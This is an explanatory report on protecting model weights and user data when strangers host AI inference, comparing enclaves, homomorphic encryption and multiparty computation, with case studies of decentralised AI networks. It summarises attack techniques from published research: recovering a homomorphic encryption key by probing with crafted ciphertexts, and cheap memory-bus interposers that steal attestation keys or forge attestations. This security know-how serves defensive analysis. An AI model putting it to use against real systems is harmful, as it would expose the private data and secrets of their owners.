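# Combining trusted execution environments with homomorphic encryption or multiparty computation when the model owner and the data owner differ

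## Who is being protected from whom, and with which tools?

Secure computation is the field of cryptography and computer security that studies how to compute on data while keeping it secret from whoever does the computing. In artificial intelligence, the trained model is a secret too. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, may be a company's main asset, while the data it processes, such as medical records or contracts, usually belong to somebody else. A third party may own the computer that runs the model on the data.

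This problem can be addressed with trusted hardware or with cryptography. Trusted execution environments (TEEs), or enclaves, are hardware-isolated areas of a computer whose memory the operating system cannot read or alter. The cryptographic methods include homomorphic encryption (HE), which lets a machine compute on data without decrypting it, and multiparty computation (MPC), in which several parties jointly compute a result without showing one another their inputs. According to *ORQ* (2025), a paper on analysing private data, enclaves have the lowest overhead but the greatest risks, while fully homomorphic encryption remains orders of magnitude slower. A hybrid design combines an enclave with HE or MPC in the hope that each will make up for some weakness of the other.

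### Three owners and one machine

Suppose a company has trained a model to detect likely tumours in chest scans, and a hospital wants to use it on its patients' scans. They rent a machine from a third party to run the model. The company is the model owner, the hospital is the data owner, and the third party, which owns and runs the machine, is the host. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, identifies the same parties but calls the host the "service provider".

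The company must not learn the scans or the diagnoses. The hospital must not learn the model's weights or architecture, because it could then run the model indefinitely without paying. The host must not learn any of these. Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022), in *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, count the receiver of the result as a separate role. Here the hospital is the receiver, but in another arrangement the diagnosis might go to an insurer who should never see the scan.

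The model owner, the data owner and the host each have reason to treat the other two as possible attackers. The host is the hardest to defend against because it controls the machine, the network and the storage. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft threat model for cloud computing, adds a hostile customer renting space on the same physical computer and an insider on the tenant's side.

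The problem is much simpler when one party holds two of the roles. If the company runs the model in its own data centre, it already has the weights, so only the scans and diagnoses need hiding. If the hospital installs the model on its own servers, the scans never leave the building and only the weights need hiding, but they must be hidden from a party with physical access to the machine. If the hospital trained the model itself and only rents the hardware, it owns all the secrets and can encrypt them under one key.

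When the company, the hospital and the host are separate parties, both the weights and the scans must be unreadable to the host. The company and the hospital cannot share one key, because anyone holding it could decrypt both.

### Curious parties and cheating parties

How much protection the hospital needs depends on how badly the others might behave. Lindell (2021), in *Secure Multiparty Computation*, sets out the usual categories. A semi-honest host runs exactly the agreed computation but keeps a copy of everything that passes through and tries to learn from it. A malicious host may do anything, including swapping the model, changing a number, sending crafted replies or stopping halfway. Lindell places the covert adversary between these two. It will cheat but runs a known risk of getting caught, so this category suits settings where detection brings a real penalty.

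Much of the cryptographic literature assumes semi-honest parties. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) object in *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* that this assumption fails wherever somebody profits from deviating. For example, a host that charges by the scan can run a smaller, cheaper model and keep the savings.

That kind of cheating breaks integrity, which means that the right model ran correctly on the right scan. Confidentiality is a separate property, which means that nobody learns what they should not. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of blockchain technology and AI, write the integrity condition as Output = Program(Input). A host can break integrity alone by returning a false diagnosis without reading the scan, or confidentiality alone by reading the scan and returning a correct diagnosis. Still, the two properties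 depend on each other. As Allen and colleagues point out, a perfectly private channel is useless if the software receiving the queries forwards them all to an insurance company. Encrypting the scan therefore helps the hospital only if it knows which program will receive the scan.

Lindell describes a thought experiment that provides a common standard of security. In it, the company sends its weights and the hospital its scan to an incorruptible outsider, who runs the model, gives the hospital the diagnosis and forgets the rest. A protocol is secure if no attacker can do more harm against it than in this imagined arrangement. Enclaves replace the outsider with a chip, homomorphic encryption gives the work to someone who cannot read the data, and multiparty computation divides the role among several parties.

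### Enclaves

On an ordinary server, the operating system and the hypervisor (the layer that runs several virtual machines on one computer) can read and change what the programs above them are doing. An enclave is a protected area that the processor blocks from outside access, even by the operating system or hypervisor. Intel's SGX draws the boundary around a single process, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP draw it around a whole virtual machine, so developers can move existing software inside without rewriting it.

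Data also travel between the processor and separate memory chips, where someone with access to the machine could read them. The processor therefore encrypts data on the way out and decrypts them on the way back, so they are readable only inside the processor package. Current server chips use deterministic encryption, which means the same value written to the same memory location gives the same ciphertext. Allen and colleagues explain this as a tradeoff that lets the protection scale to terabytes of memory but also lets someone who taps the wires see when a value repeats.

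The remaining piece is remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which code is running. When an enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the code inside and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. In the hospital example, following the reference design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the exchange runs like this:

1. The company encrypts the weights, gives the encrypted file to the host, and keeps the key on a key server.
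2. The host starts the enclave, which generates a fresh key pair and sends the key server an attestation containing the public half.
3. The key server checks the signature and the fingerprint, encrypts the weight key so that only this enclave can open it, and sends it back. The host carries the message but cannot read it.
4. The hospital checks the attestation in the same way and encrypts the scan for the enclave.
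5. The enclave decrypts the weights and the scan, runs the model on them, and encrypts the diagnosis for the hospital.

The model works on plain numbers inside the boundary, which is why enclaves are fast.

Attestation identifies the code running in the enclave, but someone still has to read that code to know what it does. If the company builds the enclave program, the hospital cannot be sure that it has no hidden way to copy scans out, and the company has the same worry about its weights if the host builds it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that every party be able to audit the program, that it contain no secrets of its own, and that its build be reproducible, so that each party can compile the source and compare the result with the published binary.

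The attestations in use can fall short of this. In *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels of attestation, covering the chip, the firmware, the operating system kernel and the applications. Basic deployments mainly attest the chip and the firmware, and only at launch, so a hospital may get a valid signature but little information about the software that handles its scans. A protected virtual machine also hides its contents from the host but treats everything inside it as mutually trusted. If the company's code runs in the same machine as the scan, the hardware does not isolate one from the other. Thijsman and colleagues add a second layer of software isolation for that reason.

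All of this depends on the chip maker and on physical security. Allen and colleagues note that the design does not prevent a manufacturer from issuing valid attestations for a fake enclave, for example in league with a spy agency. The protection is also aimed at hostile software. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) points out that the threat model for protected virtual machines excludes physical attacks and side channels (indirect leaks, such as the pattern of memory addresses that a program accesses), and that an attestation does not identify who operates the machine. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2025), considers the technology a useful extra layer of defence but insufficient against a hostile administrator (the host, in the example) who mounts targeted, active attacks.

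### Homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, the host keeps full control of the machine but cannot read the data. In *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, Craig Gentry compares this to a jeweller giving a worker gold in a locked box with gloves fitted through the walls, so that the worker can make a ring but cannot take the gold.

Gentry illustrates homomorphic encryption with a scheme that needs only whole-number arithmetic. The secret key is an odd number, such as 101. To encrypt a bit, the hospital picks a small random number, odd if the bit is 1 and even if it is 0, and adds a random multiple of 101. To decrypt, it finds the distance from the ciphertext to the nearest multiple of 101. The bit is 1 if that distance is odd and 0 if it is even.

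- Encrypting 1 with the small number 3 gives 3 + 7 × 101 = 710.
- Encrypting 0 with the small number 4 gives 4 + 12 × 101 = 1,216.
- The host adds the ciphertexts: 710 + 1,216 = 1,926, which is 7 away from 19 × 101. Seven is odd, so the result decrypts to 1, and 1 + 0 = 1.
- The host multiplies them: 710 × 1,216 = 863,360, which is 12 away from 8,548 × 101. Twelve is even, so the result decrypts to 0, and 1 × 0 = 0.

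The host did both calculations without knowing the key. Addition here wraps around, so 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and multiplying bits is enough to build any computation, including a neural network.

Cryptographers call the small numbers noise, and decryption fails if the noise grows too large. The 12 above came from 3 × 4. Suppose the host multiplies again, by 914, which is 5 + 9 × 101 and so an encryption of 1. The noise becomes 12 × 5 = 60. Because 60 is more than half of 101, the nearest multiple of 101 is now the one above, 41 away. Since 41 is odd, the hospital reads 1 instead of the correct 0, and nothing signals the error.

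Adding ciphertexts raises the noise slowly, but multiplying them raises it fast, because the product's noise has roughly as many digits as the two input noises combined. A larger key leaves more room for noise. In a "levelled" scheme, the designer picks a key large enough for a fixed number of successive multiplications. A neural network multiplies by weights at every layer, so a deep model soon uses up that allowance. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) removes the limit by bootstrapping. The hospital gives the host an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the host runs the decryption procedure under encryption, which yields a new ciphertext of the same bit with less noise. In Gentry's analogy, the gloves stiffen after a minute, so the worker puts the whole box inside a second box that already contains the key to the first. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Viand, Knabenhans and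 Hithnawi, 2023) reports that bootstrapping takes so much computation that applications usually avoid it.

Homomorphic encryption relies on a hard mathematical problem, so the hospital does not have to trust the host's chip or physical security. In the scheme Gentry describes, an attacker sees many numbers close to multiples of an unknown key and has to find the key. This is easy if the key is 101. No known method is practical at the sizes Gentry suggests, but at a typical security setting of 128, the ciphertext of a single bit would take up about four gigabytes. Modern schemes use a related problem, learning with errors, which also hides the message behind a little noise.

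The scheme protects the company's weights less well than the hospital's scan. Usually the scan is encrypted, while the weights are plain numbers in the host's memory. This is fine when the company is the host, and Viand and colleagues give this kind of private prediction service as an important use of HE. But a separate host could read the weights. Thijsman and colleagues note that standard FHE neither hides the algorithm from the server nor supports several clients who distrust one another. If the company encrypted its weights under the hospital's public key, the host could read nothing, but it could secretly pass the encrypted weights to the hospital, which could decrypt them. Variants with several keys exist, but they often need even more computation.

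Plain HE also does not protect integrity. Suppose 710 is the encrypted diagnosis, with 1 meaning a tumour. The host cannot read it, but can add 1 and return 711. The hospital then finds a distance of 4, which is even, and reads "no tumour". The scheme is useful because anyone can alter a ciphertext in a meaningful way, but this also lets the host tamper with the result, and the hospital cannot tell whether the host ran the agreed computation.

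A malicious host can turn this into an attack on confidentiality. In the toy scheme, it sends the hospital even numbers in place of real results. A number below half of 101 decrypts to 0, and a number a little above half decrypts to 1, because the nearest multiple is then 101. If the hospital reacts visibly to one of the answers, say by ordering a second scan, the host can try 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 64, then repeatedly halve the gap between the highest number that gave 0 and the lowest that gave 1. Eleven numbers are enough to find the key, which lets the host read every scan it has kept.

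Viand and colleagues report that researchers have built practical attacks of this general type against all the major FHE schemes. Yet *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) observes that most research still assumes a semi-honest server. The remedies are to attach a cryptographic proof that the host ran the right computation, or to run the HE program inside an enclave and rely on attestation. Viand and colleagues argued in 2023 that attacks had damaged the confidentiality of enclaves far more than their integrity. But some flaws compromise both, such as ÆPIC Leak, a processor flaw that Allen and colleagues describe, which let software attackers forge attestations as well as extract secrets.

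### Multiparty computation

Multiparty computation replaces the single machine with several. Suppose the company and the hospital rent two machines, from host A and host B, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 112 becomes 12. The hospital splits a pixel value of 12 into two secret shares by giving host A a random number, 57, and host B 55, since 57 + 55 = 112. The company splits its number, 30, into 83 for A and 47 for B. Host A's 57 is equally compatible with every possible pixel value, so it reveals nothing about the pixel.

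To add the two secrets, each host adds the shares it holds:

- Host A computes 57 + 83 = 140, which wraps to 40.
- Host B computes 55 + 47 = 102, which wraps to 2.
- Together the results give 42, which is 12 + 30.

Neither host saw a secret, and they exchanged no messages. Multiplication is harder because the product (57 + 55) × (83 + 47) contains the terms 57 × 47 and 55 × 83, which both combine numbers from the two hosts. The hosts therefore have to exchange masked values. Random numbers prepared in advance, such as Beaver triples, make this quick, but a large model still generates a lot of traffic.

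The simplest form of secret sharing splits a secret into two pieces, both of which are needed to recover it. Lindell explains Shamir's more flexible method, which hides the secret in a random curve and gives each party one point on it. With a straight line and three parties, any two can recover the secret and one alone learns nothing. What a protocol can guarantee depends on how many parties are corrupt. If fewer than half are corrupt, and given suitable communication channels, the parties can compute any function and the honest ones are certain to get their answer. If half or more may be corrupt, as when one of two hosts is, the inputs can still stay private and the answer correct, but a corrupt party may take the output and leave the others with nothing.

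This setup assumes that A and B do not collude. If they pool their shares, they can recover the scan and the weights simply by adding them together, and neither owner would notice. The company and the hospital could avoid this risk by acting as the two parties themselves, since neither will help the other steal its own secret, but then both must supply computing power and stay connected throughout.

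A basic protocol also assumes that the parties are semi-honest. If host B reports 3 where it should report 2, the total comes out as 43 and nobody can tell. Protocols built for malicious parties check for this, with extra overhead. Even these do not verify which model ran, because MPC computes on whatever inputs the parties supply, and the company might supply the weights of an older, worse model. For such cases, Lindell suggests requiring signed inputs and verifying the signature inside the computation. The result may also reveal something about the inputs, as it can with HE and enclaves.

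### Three questions about failure

Each tool rests on a different assumption, so a comparison should cover what happens when an assumption is false. For any combination of the tools, it should specify whether the scans, the weights, or the correctness of the diagnosis would be lost if somebody breaks the enclave, if parties who should be independent collude, or if the host deviates from the agreed computation. The losses for each tool on its own are as follows.

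| Design | Somebody breaks the enclave | Parties collude | The host deviates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave alone | Scans and weights exposed; forged diagnoses possible | No further loss, if both owners have checked the code | Attestation reveals altered code; the host can still stop the machine or feed it stale data |
| HE alone, scan encrypted, weights readable by the host | No enclave to break | Scans stay secret; the host can pass the weights to the hospital | False diagnosis without warning; the hospital's key, and so the scans, at risk |
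| MPC between two hosts, semi-honest protocol | No enclave to break | Scans and weights exposed | False diagnosis without warning; secrets may leak too |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of thieves who copy encrypted weights now and wait for a way to decrypt them later. A host who stores every encrypted scan can do the same, so a leaked key or a mathematical breakthrough years from now could expose today's scans. Changing the key afterwards would not help, because the old key would still decrypt the old copies.

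## Why do decentralised AI businesses need to hide the model and the data from the same machine?

The company, the hospital and the host in the earlier example could meet, sign contracts and take one another to court. Decentralised AI businesses often lack those protections. They build networks in which independent owners rent out their computers, usually with a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly) to match customers with machines and handle payment. Many of these networks are permissionless, so anyone may join as a host without approval. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes such a network, run by the firm Manifold Labs, and calls its hosts "anonymous and unverified".

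The owner of a valuable model and the owner of private data therefore need protection from the same stranger.

### What the networks sell

| Deal | Who pays | Who holds a secret | Who owns the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid inference | The user, for each request | The developer (weights) and the user (prompts and answers) | An independent host |
| Fine-tuning a leased model | A service developer pays the model owner and the hosts; end users pay the service developer | The model owner (weights), the service developer (training data) and the end users (queries) | Independent hosts |
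| Pooled training | The participants, from a common fund | The participants jointly (the finished weights), plus anyone who supplies private data | Independent hosts |
| Data market | The model owner, who wants to buy data | The model owner (weights) and the data owner (the dataset) | Independent hosts, the seller, or buyer and seller together |

Inference means running a trained model on new input. Paid inference is like the hospital example, except that the model runs on a stranger's computer instead of a rented server.

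Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further training, brings in more owners. NVIDIA's *Exploring the Case of Super Protocol with Self-Sovereign AI* gives a worked example from Super Protocol, an AI marketplace. A developer wants to sell an assistant that handles people's private records. It leases a base model by the hour from an owner who does not allow downloads, and trains an extra layer on its own private data. The model and the data are stored encrypted in a decentralised storage network. When the developer places an order, smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) pick machines that meet the requirements. A program called the trusted loader starts inside an enclave on each machine and publishes its attestation on the blockchain. The owners check this attestation before handing over their keys. The loader then decrypts the files, compares their hashes with the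 expected ones and starts the training. The new layer goes back to the developer's storage, and the model owner and the machine owners collect their hourly fees.

According to NVIDIA, the loader will become open source after a trial phase. Until then, the owners can match its fingerprint but cannot read its source code.

NEAR AI, a company that builds AI services around the NEAR blockchain, describes participants who pool funds, train a model together and share the profits without having to trust one another. The weights do not exist when the deal begins, but if one participant could copy them after training, it could sell answers more cheaply and the others' shares would lose their value. The weights therefore have to stay hidden from their owners as well as from the hosts.

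In a data market, the buyer wants to know whether a dataset will improve its model before paying for it. Allen and colleagues compare this to buying a used car, since the buyer cannot see the quality. The usual remedy is a free sample, but the buyer can use a sample of data even if the sale falls through. Among the networks Allen and colleagues survey, Vana pools personal data that people export from services such as Reddit and Spotify, processes it in enclaves and passes 80% of the fees to the contributors. Ocean Protocol lets buyers run their algorithms on the seller's own servers. The data stays with the seller, but a buyer with a secret model would need protection from the seller.

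### Why secrecy makes a model saleable

Training a model is expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing. *OML*, a proposal by Cheng, Contente and colleagues from the Sentient Foundation and several universities, contrasts the two usual ways of offering a model. In a closed service, the owner keeps the weights and answers queries over the internet. In an open release, the owner publishes the weights and can then neither charge effectively for their use nor prevent misuse. A developer who sends readable weights to an anonymous host is in much the same position as one who has published them.

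Economists know a more general version of this problem, in which an inventor has to show an idea to sell it, but a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models the problem and proposes an enclave as the remedy. Suppose an invention is worth 100 with an investor's backing and 50 if the inventor develops it alone. Without protection, the inventor shows nothing and keeps 50, and the investor gets nothing. With the enclave, an AI agent for each side examines the invention and bargains over the price. If they agree, the enclave releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise, it deletes everything. The two sides split the extra 50 equally, so the inventor ends up with 75 and the investor with 25. In paid inference, the enclave never releases the model, even after payment, and the buyer receives only answers.

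The argument needs a secure enclave, and Stephenson and colleagues also calculate when an enclave would be worth breaking. For a single enclave, let ω be the value of the secret, p the chance that somebody detects the breach and C the penalty for the provider. The provider has no reason to break it as long as the expected gain, (1 − p)ω, is no larger than the expected loss, pC. The secret is therefore safe if

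ω ≤ C × p / (1 − p).

With a one-in-five chance of detection, the secret can be worth at most a quarter of the penalty.

In this formula, C is high for a large cloud company because it has a reputation, contracts, and customers who would leave after a scandal. An anonymous host stands to lose little more than its deposit and its future earnings from the network, and p may also be small if the machine is in the host's own building. The more valuable the model, the riskier it is to run on such a host, so the hardware has to provide the protection that the penalty provides elsewhere.

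Most people use AI through a company that both owns and hosts the model, so only the users' data need protection. Users rely on the company's terms, its legal duties and its interest in keeping customers. This may be enough for some business customers. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a proposal for distributed inference, treats contracts and control over where the computation happens as useful even without cryptographic confidentiality. Cheng and colleagues are more critical of this arrangement because the company can filter users' inputs, alter the outputs or change the model without telling anyone.

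Contracts also protect secrets poorly, as Stephenson and colleagues point out. The injured party has to discover the misuse, collect evidence and pay for a lawsuit, and nobody can watch every place where a copied secret might turn up. NVIDIA adds that startups often have no reputation to offer. An enclave could therefore also be useful to a small company in an ordinary data centre.

Cheng and colleagues also developed a way to charge for models without hiding them. Before giving a model to a host, the owner trains it on secret pairs of questions and answers, with a different set for every copy. The host puts down a deposit and promises to report each paid use. Testers then pose as ordinary customers and ask the secret questions. If the secret answer comes back and the host did not report the query, the host can lose its deposit, and the pairs show whose copy it was. This raises p and C in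 the formula instead of hiding the weights. It catches cheating only afterwards, and it does not stop the host from reading users' prompts, so it suits a developer who wants revenue better than a hospital that wants privacy.

### NEAR AI's proposal

In 2025 NEAR AI proposed a system that keeps the weights secret and still lets strangers run them. A sale of inference would run like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and publishes the encrypted file. Anyone can store it, but only an enclave can decrypt it.
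2. A host loads the file into a protected virtual machine that spans the processor and the GPU, the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic.
3. The user sends a prompt with proof of payment. The program in the enclave enforces the payment terms, so the host cannot give away or resell answers on the side.
4. The enclave runs the model and returns the answer with a record of the computing power it used. The user also gets confirmation that the expected model ran.

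The second step depends on attestation, as in the hospital example. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, which describes a similar design, stresses that the model provider and the user must each check the enclave.

Payments go through payment channels, which let two parties make many small payments and settle the total on the blockchain later. A host can still accept a request and then do nothing, which an enclave cannot prevent. NEAR AI handles this with the mechanism described in *Proof of Response* (Polosukhin and Skidanov, 2025). A participant who requests data from another gets a response within a time fixed in advance, proof that a link on the way to the other party broke, or a payment that grows with the delay.

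The same design could also let a customer fine-tune a published model on private data, using somebody else's hardware, and then keep the result or rent it out. Model creators could build in safety restrictions that hosts cannot remove.

NEAR AI chose enclaves over cryptography. It rejects zero-knowledge machine learning, which attaches a mathematical proof that a model ran correctly, because the technique does not provide confidentiality. Allen and colleagues explain that whoever produces the proof must hold all the secret inputs in readable form. When the model and the data have different owners, either the host or one of the owners would therefore see both the weights and the prompt. Avoiding this requires MPC, which also lets several parties produce the proof jointly.

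NEAR AI rejects homomorphic encryption because of its "massive overhead", which is hard to dispute for large models. *Fortytwo* (2025), a paper on another decentralised inference network, reports that one encrypted run of a miniature image classifier takes seconds to minutes, compared with microseconds without encryption. NEAR AI's announcement does not discuss MPC, the cryptographic tool that best fits two owners with separate secrets. MPC would probably have been too slow as well. Allen and colleagues cite about five minutes per token, or word fragment, for a fairly small language model run under MPC.

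NEAR AI treats side-channel leaks, the known weakness of enclaves, as "an addressable problem". That is optimistic for a network of unknown hosts, who have unlimited time alone with the machine.

NEAR AI calls its later cloud service a step towards the 2025 proposal. The user's device encrypts the prompt, a protected virtual machine decrypts it and runs the model, and the user can request an attestation report. These steps protect the user, but they do not yet create a market where independent developers sell secret weights.

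The service has also had a breach of a kind that no hardware boundary prevents. According to the news digest of zkSecurity, a security firm, NEAR AI reported that attackers got in through SGLang, a program for serving language models, and could run their own code. The breach exposed user data and possibly live confidential requests.

### What the other networks run

Manifold Labs has published the most detailed account of how a network admits a stranger's machine. Its platform, Targon, uses Intel TDX with NVIDIA GPUs that have their own protected mode. Patidar and colleagues describe the process as follows:

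- **Preparation.** The host requests a virtual machine. Targon copies a standard system image, encrypts its disk with a new random key and calculates the fingerprint that an unaltered start-up should produce. It stores the key and the fingerprint together in a service called the key broker.
- **Start-up.** The host downloads the image and starts it. Before the operating system has fully loaded, a small program inside obtains an attestation from the processor and sends it to the broker. The broker has Intel's verification service check the signature, and releases the disk key only if the fingerprint matches.
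- **Binding.** The broker ties the virtual machine to the host's internet address, which makes it harder to copy the disk and start it elsewhere. A host whose address changes has to request a new machine.
- **Repeat checks.** About every 72 minutes, other members of the network, called validators, send the machine a fresh random number. It must return a new attestation containing that number, so an old recording will not pass. The attestation also contains a signed report from the GPUs.

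A machine that fails a check goes offline and receives no more work. Validators also use the results to calculate what each host earns, so a host has to keep passing to get paid.

The design decentralises the machines more than the trust. Targon builds the image and runs the key broker, and validators have to forward attestations to that broker because they can't access Intel's verification service themselves. Patidar and colleagues leave independent verification of the machines by customers to future work. For now, a model owner and a data owner who use Targon together both depend on Manifold Labs, Intel and NVIDIA.

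A more serious gap is that the threat model gives the attacker full physical control of the machine but assumes that Intel's and NVIDIA's protections will hold. Rezabek and colleagues observed that the threat model for protected virtual machines excludes physical attacks.

Customers accept these risks partly because they expect lower prices. Patidar and colleagues promise secure computing at "a fraction of the traditional cost" but give no price comparison. Allen and colleagues are sceptical of such claims across the industry. Networks usually advertise a price per GPU-hour, which can mislead when the connections between machines are slow, and Allen and colleagues call for direct comparisons with centralised services. They see the best prospects in inference jobs that can wait, such as summarising meetings or reviewing documents.

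Other networks have chosen the same hardware. 0G (2026) announced that every inference call on its live network runs in an enclave, which signs the response. Secret Network's *Stop letting rogue server hosts steal your client data* describes a partnership offering enclave inference through Morpheus, another marketplace. Allen and colleagues list NEAR AI, RedPill, Venice, Tinfoil and Chutes among the providers with enclave inference in production. Enclave inference for large models became practical when the protected mode of NVIDIA's H100 GPU became generally available in June 2024. Before then, an enclave would have had to run these models without a GPU.

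### Where cryptography is in use

The best argument for a hybrid design is that anonymous hosts have both the opportunity and the motive to attack the hardware. *Why Privacy Matters in Decentralized AI*, published by the decentralised AI network Nesa, makes this case and argues that only a hybrid stack, with lightweight encrypted computation as one part, is enough. The same page gives the slowdown from homomorphic encryption as 10,000 to 1,000,000 times, which explains why the argument has had so little effect on what companies sell. Decentralisation has pushed them towards enclaves, and they use cryptography mainly where the computation is small.

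Key management is the clearest example. Allen and colleagues identify threshold signing as the most widespread use of MPC in the blockchain industry. It splits a private key among several parties so that a minimum number of them can sign together without assembling the whole key. Signing takes far less computation than running a language model, which needs billions of multiplications for every word.

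Simple statistics are also feasible. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025), a data-market design from the non-profit OpenMined, treats MPC, HE and enclaves as interchangeable parts. In one test, 1,000 participants each split their health data into three secret shares for different servers, which revealed only group totals. For an audit of 70 million events from its feed, LinkedIn ran the auditors' queries on its own systems and added statistical noise to the results. The auditors had no secret model, so they lost nothing by letting the data owner act as host.

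Running even small models under cryptographic protection is barely practical. *PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for the data market described above, in which a buyer's model is scored against a seller's data before the sale. The score combines how badly the model does on the seller's examples, how unsure it is about them and how varied they are, because varied examples that confuse a model tend to improve it. The seller commits to the dataset so that it cannot be changed later and picks a small representative sample. The buyer spot-checks that choice. The two parties then run the model on the sample and compute the score under cryptographic protection, with no outside host. A smart contract holds deposits from both parties, and a party that quits partway loses its deposit.

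This protocol withstands malicious parties, and its interactive phase takes up to 15 minutes for models with millions of parameters. It requires the buyer to train a smaller copy of its model, split that copy into three blocks and reveal the middle one to the seller. The language models on the decentralised networks have billions of parameters, a thousand times more, and Wong and colleagues tested the link to a blockchain market only as a proof of concept.

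Nillion came closest to running a hybrid as a commercial service. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, the company planned to combine MPC, homomorphic encryption, enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs, and was working on a way to evaluate AI models by combining enclaves with a specialised MPC protocol. Nillion (2025) reported nearly 500 million stored secrets and more than 1.5 million AI inferences on its network by October 2025. According to Nillion's *Blind Modules*, the storage service could encrypt data or split them into secret shares, while language models ran in enclaves.

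Nillion protected data differently in storage and while the model ran. It typically spread the shares of a stored document over three machines, so breaking into one of them revealed nothing. But a single machine ran the model, and its enclave had to hold the prompt in readable form, so anyone who broke that enclave could read the prompt.

Even this partial hybrid has since shrunk. Nillion has shut down the storage cluster it ran and advises developers not to use the service for new applications unless they run their own storage machines, though the code remains open source. The enclave services continue. However, on 4 December 2026 Nillion's *Secure storage and computation infrastructure for decentralized applications* still showed 1.5 million inference calls, which suggests little growth in a year unless the company has changed how it counts.

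Nillion's *Private LLMs* lists models from Google, OpenAI and Meta whose weights anyone can download. Because these weights are public, the network only has to hide the user's data from the host. That is much easier than selling a secret model, which requires hiding both the model and the data from the same machine.

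## Can an enclave be trusted when a stranger owns the machine?

An enclave on a current server chip does not reliably protect secrets from a host who is willing to open the machine. Since September 2025, researchers have built devices costing between $50 and $1,000 that sit beside the memory and break the enclave's protections, in some cases by stealing the key used for remote attestation. Intel and AMD say they did not design server enclaves to withstand such attacks.

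### Designed for a guarded building

Intel's first enclaves ran on personal computers and protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. The processor could detect whether somebody had altered the data or replaced it with an old copy. These checks would have slowed servers down, so chip makers dropped them and used deterministic encryption when they moved enclaves to server chips. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues trace the weakness of today's enclaves to this change.

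This was a sensible trade in a guarded building. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes Google's data centres, where armed guards and biometric locks keep strangers away from the servers. In a permissionless network, the host may keep the machine in a garage and decides who can touch the hardware, even though the enclave is meant to keep the host out.

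Networks accepted this partly because they believed physical attacks needed an expensive laboratory. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone tapping the memory wires could see which memory addresses an enclave program was using. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment.

### The memory attacks

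Four newer attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. The attacker must also control the operating system, which a host already does. DDR4 is the older generation of server memory, and DDR5 is the current one.

| Attack | Disclosed | Hardware affected | Equipment | Time with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes |
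| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | About $50 | Brief access |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | About 15 minutes |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | $159 in parts | Minutes to install |

WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, reads memory traffic without altering it. The researchers recovered an attestation key by using the repeated values that deterministic encryption reveals. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* notes that the parts are easy to find second-hand. According to the Ritual post, the researchers demonstrated the attack against the blockchain networks Secret, Phala, Crust and IntegriTEE. They joined Secret's test network with a forged attestation and received the secret seed that its nodes share.

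Battering RAM interferes with memory traffic instead of only observing it, so the attacker can read and write protected memory. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built it, and KU Leuven puts the cost at less than 50 euros.

TEE.fail extends the WireTap attack to DDR5 memory, and so to the newer servers that decentralised AI networks use. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from fully updated Intel machines and forged an attestation with nonsensical contents that still received Intel's highest trust rating. The forgery also passed the test version of Automata, a service that checks attestations for many blockchain projects. They broke a laboratory copy of BuilderNet, which assembles Ethereum blocks, and applications built with dstack, Phala's toolkit for running software in TDX. They also recovered signing keys from a cryptographic library inside a protected virtual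 machine on AMD's newest server chips.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that makes memory discard selected updates, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The memory's encryption does not reveal that an update is missing. On Intel TDX, they replaced the fingerprint of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a legitimate one. The hardware then signed the false report itself, so they did not need to steal a key. Earlier equipment for attacking DDR5 memory was bulky and slowed the memory down, which made it easier to notice. DDRop runs at full speed, and after one visit to the machine the attacker can do the rest through software.

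The low price matters because a secret is safe only as long as stealing it doesn't pay. Adding the cost of the equipment, k, to the formula from Stephenson and colleagues raises the limit on the secret's value, ω, to

ω ≤ (pC + k) / (1 − p).

Suppose an anonymous host has a $10,000 deposit (C) and a 1% chance of getting caught (p). If the equipment for an attack costs $170,000, the enclave can protect a secret worth up to about $172,000. If it costs $1,000, the limit drops to about $1,100. Even that is too high, because the host can reuse the equipment.

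### Why a leaked attestation key is worse than a leaked secret

A stolen attestation key does more damage than a host stealing one scan from an enclave, because it undermines the check that the hospital and the company make before sending anything.

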